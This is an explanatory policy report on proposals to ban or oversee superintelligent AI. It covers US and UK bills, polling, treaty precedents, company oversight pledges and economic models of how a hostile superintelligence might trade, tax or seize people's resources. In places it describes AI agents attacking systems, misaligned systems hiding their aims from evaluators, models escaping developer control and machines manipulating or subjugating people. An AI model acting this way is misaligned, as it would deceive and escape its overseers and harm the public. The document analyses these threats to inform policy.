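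The new body would be a Department of Artificial Intelligence with a seat in the Cabinet and a board of expert advisers. It would work rather like a drug regulator with extra emergency powers. As Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains, companies would need the department's authorisation to develop an advanced model and its approval to deploy one. Officials could inspect models before release and order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it. They would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built despite the ban. This provision is the least likely to work as written, because the sponsors fear a superintelligence that officials could not safely destroy.

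Under the bill, company decision-makers and individuals acting on their own could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could forfeit their assets and intellectual property, and could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently stops it from doing business.

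Prosecutors would have to prove only recklessness, not intent to break the law. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, so an executive who approved a training run knowing that the model might be good at AI research could be criminally liable. Developers often do not know what a model can do until they have trained it, so cautious developers would stay well below the legal threshold. Supporters of the bill would presumably welcome that, because punishing people after a catastrophe would achieve nothing.

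The last part of the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies, and use tools such as export controls to prevent anyone in the world from building it. These provisions would commit American diplomats to try, but they could not bind other governments. The domestic ban would not depend on whether the diplomats succeeded.

Reason's main complaint is that the bill would outlaw products people already use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list of precursors. Reason also cites a METR estimate from November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Lawyers could argue about whether that counts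 as "greatly" accelerating research, but under the bill, automating research is enough on its own.

The complaint is largely right. A court that read the sponsors' words literally would have to find several current models illegal, which contradicts the claim that a ban would leave useful AI alone. A legislator who votes for the bill thinking that it affects only a hypothetical machine has misunderstood it. The sponsors could drop that claim and say that the law should prohibit any system able to automate AI research. That position is reasonable and follows from the argument about acting early, but it means giving up some very valuable software.

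### The bill's prospects, and a British bill

The bill had little chance in a Congress where Republicans controlled both chambers. Democrats won both in the elections of 3 November 2026. The next day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House version, called for a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence to lead the party's agenda "on day 1". Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, notes that the three are separate policies, and that a future Congress would have to pass another law to undo the ban.

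Both bills were still in committee in mid-November. They will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 votes out of 100 in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. President Trump would very probably veto them. One of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing of new models, which would be the proposed department's main job. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He may simply have meant AI, which his administration now calls Super Intelligence.

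In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. The bill would try to prevent an intelligence explosion but leave out the department in the full Act. It would be easier to pass than the full Act, but it would still restrict work that AI companies already do and regard as essential. Casar would also need to define recursive self-improvement, because according to Reason the full Act uses the term once and never defines it.

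A cross-party coalition for a ban is possible. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Bannon both already oppose data centres.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on 8 September that Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligent AI. The government controls most of the timetable in the House of Commons, and a bill rarely becomes law without ministers' support. Even if the bill passed, it would have little direct effect on development in the United States and China, where companies train most frontier models. It would be useful mainly as an example to other governments.

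### Polls on a ban

Most polls show that a majority of people support a ban, though organisations that want strict regulation commissioned many of them. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 and reported that 64% thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until they could prove it safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The 64% includes both people who want a prohibition and people who want a moratorium, so it supports the Institute's own Statement fairly well but does not show majority support for the permanent ban in the Act.

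Public support depends on the measure proposed. In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, Miotti's organisation. It found that 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, but only 60% would outlaw the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll of American voters for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, a similar 63% agreed that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, while 16% disagreed and the rest were unsure.

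Majorities in two countries have supported a ban in polls spanning more than a year, which is worth taking seriously. But people can easily tell a pollster that they oppose something called superintelligence, particularly when the pollster mentions no drawbacks to a ban. Support would probably fall if pollsters mentioned that another country might build it first, or that the ban would cover AI the respondent already used. Votes on data centres are a poor substitute for better polls. American communities voted on roughly 45 data-centre measures in November 2026 and passed about 33 restrictive ones, but Landes reports that voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

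### Precedents for a worldwide ban

A ban in one country would not stop another from building superintelligence, so supporters of prohibition look for cases in which the whole world gave something up. They most often cite the Montreal Protocol, nuclear weapons and human cloning.

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut their use of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations later joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals covered. Several things made this possible. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for the chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and the largest producers expected to profit from selling them. American officials calculated that the United States would gain from cutting its own use even if nobody else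 did. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries helped poor ones pay for the change. Cheating was hard to hide because the chemicals stay in the air for decades. When emissions of one of them rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

Few of these conditions hold for superintelligence. Narrower AI might be a good substitute for a customer who wants a new medicine, but a government that wants a decisive advantage over its rivals has no substitute, and neither does an investor who backed a company because it promises superintelligence. Atmospheric measurements cannot show who has trained which systems. The condition most likely to hold is that each country would gain by stopping even if it stopped alone, but this depends on governments believing that nobody could control the system, as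 does Miotti's case for a treaty.

Nuclear weapons are a closer match, since they too offer a military advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without the weapons promised not to acquire them in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. Inspectors could check compliance because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, distinctive facilities. Many countries also had an American or Soviet security guarantee, so they had less need for weapons of their own.

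The scarce chips and visible data centres that Miotti described resemble enriched uranium and the plants that make it. This is the strongest part of the analogy, at least while superintelligence would need that much hardware. But the treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, and it has only limited the spread. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb. The world has so far survived having nine nuclear powers, but according to MIRI a single misaligned superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone. A ban on superintelligence would therefore have to work much better than the nuclear treaty has. It would be easier in one way, because no government would have to give up a weapon it already had. But everyone who negotiated over nuclear weapons knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and no comparable event has happened that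 could persuade governments about superintelligence.

Human cloning looks like the most encouraging case for supporters of a ban on superintelligence, who hope to repeat what dozens of countries did when they banned the cloning of human babies before anybody had been hurt. Those bans came soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned baby. But cloning differs from more capable AI in that there was never much demand for cloned babies, the technique usually fails in animals, most people find the idea repellent, and a country that allowed it would gain no power over its neighbours.

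The failed attempt to write a cloning treaty is more instructive than the successful national bans. In 2001, France and Germany asked the United Nations to negotiate a ban on cloning babies, a practice nearly every government opposed. The United States and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research, and countries that wanted the research refused. The negotiators gave up on a treaty, and in 2005 the General Assembly passed a nonbinding declaration. Governments agreed that the dangerous use of the technology should be banned, but not whether the ban should cover useful research closely related to it. The precursor provisions in the Sanders and Casar bill would raise the same difficulty, with much more money involved.

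### What a ban would give up

The main objection to prohibition is that it would forgo enormous benefits. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, raised it on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026).

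Supporters of a ban reply that most of these benefits do not require superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's Statement begins by acknowledging that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, and distinguishes such tools from systems that would outperform everyone at everything. This reply has some merit, since companies have barely begun to use the AI they have. But it cannot cover all the benefits, because a system powerful enough to be as dangerous as critics of superintelligence believe could presumably also cure diseases that lesser systems cannot.

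Their better reply is that a delay costs far less than extinction. A rough calculation shows when this holds. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously to ITIF's side, that a safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from its first day. A ten-year moratorium would then cost 600 million lives, while extinction would kill the 8 billion people alive now:

600 million ÷ 8 billion = 7.5%

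On these assumptions, the moratorium saves more lives than the delay loses if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls to 0.75 points. Counting future generations, who would never live if humanity died out, further strengthens the case for delay. But the moratorium will reduce the risk only if researchers use the ten years to learn how to control such a system.

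The case for a permanent ban is much weaker by the same calculation. A century without superintelligence would mean 6 billion lives lost on the generous assumption, so the ban would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 75 percentage points to be worth it. A permanent ban would also give up any help superintelligence might provide against other catastrophes, which was one of Bostrom's reasons in 2003 for wanting it built. ITIF's objection is therefore considerably stronger against the Act than against the Future of Life Institute's Statement. Sanders and Casar could meet much of it by stating in their bill the conditions for ending the prohibition.

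## The case for building it: binding oversight or a national lead

Many people who take the danger of superintelligence seriously still want to build it. Some think the gains are too large to give up, and others think somebody will build it even if one country forbids it. They disagree about the law. Several heads of AI companies have asked for outside oversight, while the Trump administration puts an American lead first and has relied mainly on companies' promises.

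### From OpenAI's essay to Amodei's three steps

OpenAI's leaders made the best-known early proposal for oversight in May 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI systems might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. According to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*, they proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The new agency would oversee only the most capable systems, and developers of weaker ones could continue without licences or audits. The three also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how much capability grows each year.

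OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" rejects a ban on practical grounds. It argues that the benefits are so large, the cost of building superintelligence is falling so steadily and so many organisations are joining in that stopping them all would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. This objection also counts against the international agency it proposes, since inspectors can restrain a dangerous project only if they can find it. But a company has less reason to hide from inspectors who will let it continue than from those enforcing a ban.

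By 2026 calls to limit the pace of AI development had returned, and they were more urgent. In July, according to Fortune (2026), employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world lacked the tools to slow progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. In September Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up.

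He was convinced because AI systems were starting to help build their own successors, which is how an intelligence explosion would begin, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he warned misaligned agents could, within six to twelve months, build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, though he did not ask anyone to stop training models.

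Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. They check whether the company follows the safety practices it describes, report incidents, and examine models during training.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

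A company can take the first step alone. Anthropic promised to do so, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei accepts that the second step needs the government's help, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. He also wants legislation, but thinks it will come too slowly for companies to wait for it. He expects the third step to be the hardest. In the meantime, he would keep advanced chips from China so that it cannot overtake the democracies while they slow down.

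Amodei believes an extra year or two, spent studying current models and improving alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His view assumes that lessons from today's models will still hold for much more capable ones. If a misaligned superintelligence would hide its aims, as MIRI expects, even an evaluator with complete access might find nothing wrong. Embedded evaluators are much better at catching carelessness, such as a company skipping a test it said it had run.

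Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out principles for legislation and argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimistic view more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence. The objection is fair, but someone who doubts that careful engineering will be enough has more reason to want outsiders to check it.

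### Whom the Frontier Act would cover

The main bill for this kind of oversight is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July. It grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that views the bill favourably.

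The bill never mentions superintelligence. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and it gives richer developers more duties. The money thresholds cover the previous three years, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
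| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The compute threshold will become less useful as algorithms improve, as will the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it.

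### How the government would license assessors

In the yearly audit, an auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, which might be a poor one. The assessment is done by what the bill calls an independent verification organisation, which judges whether the framework and the company's actual safeguards are good enough.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing assessors of AI models. Each applicant would submit a plan that sets out its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will follow up on problems, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. An assessor would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or if a model it had approved turned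 out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the licence if it had spotted the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored.

The assessor could see unredacted records and interview staff, and would report at least every six months. Its work would also cover models that a company uses only internally. The assessor could not veto a model, but it would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

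The standard for approval is permissive. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is Posner's cost-benefit test applied to AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. An assessor who agreed could expect benefits large enough to justify approving a model with a considerable chance of causing a disaster. A fixed limit on acceptable risk would prevent this.

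*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the LessWrong forum, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's position only in its list of definitions, and that the only fees the office could collect would pay for the register of developers. A very large developer would have a year after the first licence to hire an assessor. If officials took all the time the bill allows them, no company would need an assessor for about 18 months, and Amodei expects dangerous agents sooner than that.

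### When the commerce secretary could stop a model

Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

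- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this would let the secretary act before the harm itself was close.

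The secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting at most 45 days, on the basis of a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent. The company could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The company could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but until one was issued, it could bring only constitutional claims against a provisional order. Anyone who violated an order could be liable for up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for ten years.

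These procedures would give companies some protection. Fortune reported that the administration had spent two months restricting frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. The bill would make the emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could presumably still use export controls for other reasons.

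The biggest weakness of this power is that one official, the commerce secretary, would decide whether to use it. The secretary works for the president, and a president who thinks slowing down is the greater danger will not want the secretary to issue an order. The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and will lapse in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

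### The administration's case for a national lead

The administration bases its case on rivalry with China. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said at the White House on 29 September, adding that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has said, "The risk of not being first is high," according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* The administration also argues that excessive regulation could make the United States less competitive with China.

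In its fullest form, the argument is roughly that advanced AI will largely decide which country has the stronger economy and armed forces, and that China will keep developing it whatever the United States does. On this view, rules that slow American companies do not remove the danger, and they make it more likely that a rival government will control the technology and set terms for everyone else. Companies already have a reason to make their systems safe, because customers will not rely on systems they do not trust. The government should therefore, according to this argument, help companies move fast and deal with particular dangers as they appear.

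Many supporters of oversight share the concern about China, as Amodei's position on chips shows. The dispute is over how much a lead is worth. Trump's version of the race, in which there is no second place, assumes that superintelligence would be powerful enough to settle the contest permanently. A system that powerful would also be a grave danger to the winner if it could not be controlled. The assumption therefore strengthens the case for checking what American companies build, as well as the case for racing.

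Clayton's version is more modest and easier to defend, since being second clearly carries risks. But to settle the matter, he would have to compare those risks with the risk of being first with a system nobody can control. Speed is attractive if American engineers are likely to solve alignment and Chinese engineers are not, but arriving first gains nothing if neither can solve it in time.

The argument is also much stronger against some laws than others. A country that imposed a long moratorium on its own could lose its whole lead. The Frontier Act would let companies train and release models without asking permission, and most of its duties involve testing, record-keeping and reporting. Suppose the United States is a year ahead of China and these duties delay it by a month. It would still be 11 months ahead, and its companies would have made fewer avoidable mistakes. The administration can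 reasonably say that rules tend to grow, but this is a reason to draft them narrowly.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence instead of a statute. Trump and six executives signed the one-page document on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. "Super Intelligence" in the accord's title is the administration's term for AI in general.

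The companies made four commitments. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with controls against unintended hacking and against biological, chemical and cyber threats. An internal team will check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator will check them too. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

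No court can enforce these commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose an auditor and a test that suited it. But the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. The administration and the supporters of oversight therefore agree more than their speeches suggest. Both want outside checks, but they differ over who sets the standard and what happens to a company that fails.

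On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States in the lead. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the other members as Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and was previously a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*.

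Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says that the Force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. The report will be the first substantial evidence of whether the Force sees safety as part of its job or mainly as an obstacle to staying ahead. The Force's members come from law, finance, business and security, and none is an AI researcher, so it will need outside technical advice. If most of that advice comes from AI companies, the government will depend on them for its view of the risk.

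### Whether oversight would favour the companies

People have similar suspicions about the oversight that companies ask for. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to go public, and has boasted of a $30 trillion potential market. A slowdown could preserve its position. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero reports that China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold China back with "regulatory monopolies". Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture before.

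The critics allege entrenchment, which happens when rules keep new competitors out, and capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates.

The charge that regulation entrenches large companies is weak against the Frontier Act, because the heaviest duties apply only to companies with billions of dollars in revenue. A supporter quoted in Rep. Jay Obernolte's press release says smaller innovators could keep building and avoid unnecessary red tape. If anything, the bill exempts too many companies from those duties. A developer must exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds to count as large, so a company that spent heavily but sold nothing, as Safe Superintelligence might, would not qualify. It could train the first superintelligence without a safety framework, an audit or an assessor, although it would still have to report serious incidents and the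 secretary could still stop it. Congress could close this gap by using only the spending threshold.

Capture is a more serious danger, because a very large developer would choose its assessor and presumably pay it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities similarly paid credit-rating agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. An AI assessor could hardly afford to lose a very large developer as a client, because there would be so few of them.

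The bill contains safeguards. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments and revoke licences, and Congress's auditors would report each year on the assessors' independence. But the bill would also protect assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Anyone injured by an AI disaster would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. It would be better for the Under Secretary to assign the assessors and pay them from a levy on developers.

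Companies would also benefit from the bill's limits on state law, because one national standard is easier to follow than 50. States could not impose new duties on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of what this provision targets. The bill would restrict the states as soon as it became law, but the main federal duties would begin at least a year later. During that time companies might face less oversight than they do now. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei opposes broad limits on state law, which is some evidence that he wants more than lighter rules for Anthropic.

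Trump has made almost the opposite criticism, suggesting that binding rules would ruin the companies that ask for them. Amodei's essays contain a reply. He wants companies to take enough time to make models safe, but he says that progress "will still seem fast" and that a careful company can also succeed commercially. A binding rule should also put a careful company at less of a disadvantage than a voluntary promise would, because its rivals have to obey the rule too.

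The Frontier Act's ordinary duties would not come close to ruining a major developer. The maximum fine for a reporting violation, $1 million a day, would total $365 million a year, which a company with billions in revenue could survive. A long suspension of its best model would do more damage. But Anthropic has already survived a suspension of several weeks under the present system, which gives companies fewer protections than the bill would.

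### Promises that become costly

The accord works only if companies keep their promises even when doing so hurts their business. Most signatories will probably set up a board committee, since that costs little. It will be harder for a company to act if its auditor finds a serious fault in its best model just as a competitor prepares to release a rival model. The company has promised to fix the fault, but none of the four commitments requires it to hold back the model in the meantime.

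OpenAI's record gives some reason for doubt. Two months after its leaders wrote *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling superintelligence. Within a year it had broken up the team responsible. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, said it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. This is only one case, and companies have also paused work even when doing so put them at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, accepts that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it does not.

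The pressure to break promises is likely to grow. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic has filed draft papers to sell shares to the public and that xAI has raised $20 billion to expand. Investors who paid for rapid growth will not readily accept a delay. Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay, said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse of a new model but would not prevent an intelligence explosion inside the company.

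Anthropic has argued that voluntary safety plans need the support of law. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, more than 16 companies had committed to such plans. Anthropic welcomed this but said governments needed to enforce transparency about the plans and help measure the risks. The same reasoning applies to the accord. Six companies have now promised to bring in outside auditors. A law requiring outside audits would cost the companies that keep their promise very little and would stop their competitors from gaining an advantage by breaking it.

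## How economists treat the risk: incentives and trade-offs

A law that fines companies for breaking safety promises gives them a financial incentive to keep those promises. Some economists ask whether incentives could also restrain a superintelligence. Even one with the wrong goals might leave people alone if it would lose more than it gained by harming them. Others assume the danger exists and ask how much of it people should accept in return for faster growth and longer lives. Few economists have studied either question. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, listed existential risk from AI among the topics economists had neglected, although he still regarded it as science fiction.

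### When a superintelligence would trade

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, accepts most of the argument for expecting disaster. He imagines a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and seeks resources. To make paperclips, it needs zinc that people own, which it can buy or steal. Thompson then removes people's defences in this scenario one at a time.

In the mildest case a government can still punish the system, for example by capping its electricity or seizing a bond it has posted. The system does best if it steals and nobody responds, less well if it trades, and worst if it steals and the government punishes it. It will therefore trade if it expects theft to be punished, and people will punish theft only if that harms them less than putting up with it. Suppose a theft leaves people 50 units worse off, while recovering the zinc and punishing the system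 leaves them 20 worse off. They will punish theft, so the system trades. If punishment would leave them 80 worse off, they will put up with the theft, so the system steals. The harm from punishment is likely to grow as people come to depend on AI, because disconnecting a system that runs hospitals and power grids could easily do more harm than the theft.

Suppose next that no government can punish the system, but equally strong rivals control other areas and people can move some of their production there. The system can now "skim", which means taking little enough that people stay. Suppose taking everything yields 100 once and then 20 a period, because most producers have left, while skimming yields 40 every period. The choice depends on the system's discount factor, *d*, the value it places today on one unit it will receive next period. Skimming is worth 40/(1 − *d*) and taking everything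 is worth 100 + 20*d*/(1 − *d*), so skimming is worth at least as much when *d* is at least 0.75. Thompson assumes that the rivals do not collude and that at least one of them would treat newcomers better.

If one system rules everywhere, people have no exit. Thompson borrows an idea from Mancur Olson, an economist who studied predatory governments. A ruler who can take a share of everything people produce has an "encompassing interest" in keeping them productive. Suppose output is 100 a period, and people who lose all of it produce nothing afterwards. Taking everything yields 100 once, while taking 40 a period is worth 40/(1 − *d*). Restraint pays when:

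40/(1 − *d*) > 100, so *d* > 0.6

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan. It might even bind itself to a fixed tax, because people who trusted the limit would produce more. By the same reasoning, a system that enslaved people would feed and educate them if that raised their output. People would survive under such a ruler, but their permanent loss of power would still be an existential catastrophe, so Thompson's argument addresses only extinction and ruin.

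His last case is a system that has only one chance to take anything and so has no future income to protect. People can respond by producing only what they need to live, which leaves nothing worth stealing, and the system then has to pay in advance if it wants more. Suppose the goods are worth 50 to the system on delivery, while ignoring people and looking elsewhere is worth 30. It will pay in advance if its discount factor is at least 30/50, or 0.6.

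Thompson presents this as the bleakest case, yet people receive their best possible payoff in it if the system is patient, because the system cannot force anyone to work. His own remarks on enslavement suggest that a real system could. It would also be very hard to organise a strike by all of humanity.

The table gives the general form of each case.

| Case | The system's options, from best to worst | When it shows restraint |
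|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Unpunished theft; trade; punished theft | Punishing costs people less than the theft does |
| Competition | Theft; skimming; what remains after people leave; trade | *d* ≥ (theft − skimming) / (theft − what remains) |
| Monopoly | Theft; taxing; what remains after output falls; trade | *d* ≥ (theft − taxing) / (theft − what remains) |
| Credit | Theft of a surplus; trade; ignoring people; theft from people who have little | *d* ≥ ignoring people / trade |

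### If people are no longer useful

The monopoly case assumes that the system earns less after a theft than it would from taxing. This would be false if the system could make better use of people's land, metals and energy itself. Suppose it could produce 60 a period from those resources. Seizing them would yield 100 at once and 60 in every later period, compared with 40 a period from taxing. Seizure would then be better for the system at any discount factor, and its advantage would grow with the system's patience. Patience therefore protects people only while the system gains more from supporting and taxing them than from using their resources itself.

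Thompson's defence is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A superintelligence might make zinc more efficiently than people do, but it would leave the zinc to them because its time would be better spent designing tiny machines. The principle is sound, but it does not guarantee that a worker earns enough to live on. If the land that feeds one worker would yield the system 10 units of value as a solar farm, and the worker produces only 3, the system would gain more by taking the land than it does by trading with the worker.

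Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines an economy that AI has made enormously productive while food remains scarce. Wages could fall to zero if machines did all the work, and other uses of land and energy could raise the price of food above what most people could afford. This is a thought experiment, but it shows that a superintelligence that respected property rights could still leave most people without the means to live.

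Human labour might also become worthless to a system that did not need people's resources. Such a system would have no reason to rob people or to limit its pollution. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to do less harm, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to do so. Payment would work only if people had something the system wanted.

The discount factor may also be lower than Thompson expects. A system that could double its resources every year would value a unit next year at half a unit today, however long it expected to exist. With *d* at 0.5, taking 40 a year is worth 80, less than the 100 it could take at once. Restraint would be least attractive during an intelligence explosion, when the system could put new resources to use fastest. If it also thought that people might switch it off or build a rival, it would have another reason not to wait.

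These calculations treat the superintelligence as one agent with fixed aims that bargains with people who know what they want. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, doubts that economists can rely on these assumptions. Advanced systems might rewrite, copy or merge themselves. They might also change people's preferences through persuasion, in which case they could get people's zinc without stealing it.

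Thompson shows that a hostile superintelligence would not necessarily destroy humanity, although short versions of the risk argument tend to assume it would. But the protection he describes is strongest while people still run the mines and power stations, and weakens as machines replace those workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over human governments for much the same reason.

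### Gans's self-restraining machine

Thompson's superintelligence is already powerful, whereas the economist Joshua Gans asks in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) whether a paperclip maximiser would choose to become powerful. He uses a model of a "jungle" economy, in which the strong can take whatever they like from the weak. His AI starts with no power and has to use resources to gain it. If every increase in power brings in more resources than it uses, and the AI can draw the resources for each increase from what it has already taken, it will carry on until it can take everything, as in the usual paperclip story.

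Gans then assumes that an AI can improve only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. Because such a specialist would be stronger than its creator and have a different goal, it would take the creator's resources and use them to gain more power, leaving the creator with no paperclips. A superintelligent paperclip maker would foresee this alignment problem and never switch the specialist on. It would still create research assistants, which could not seize anything, but without the specialist it would remain weak and have to obtain its resources by trade.

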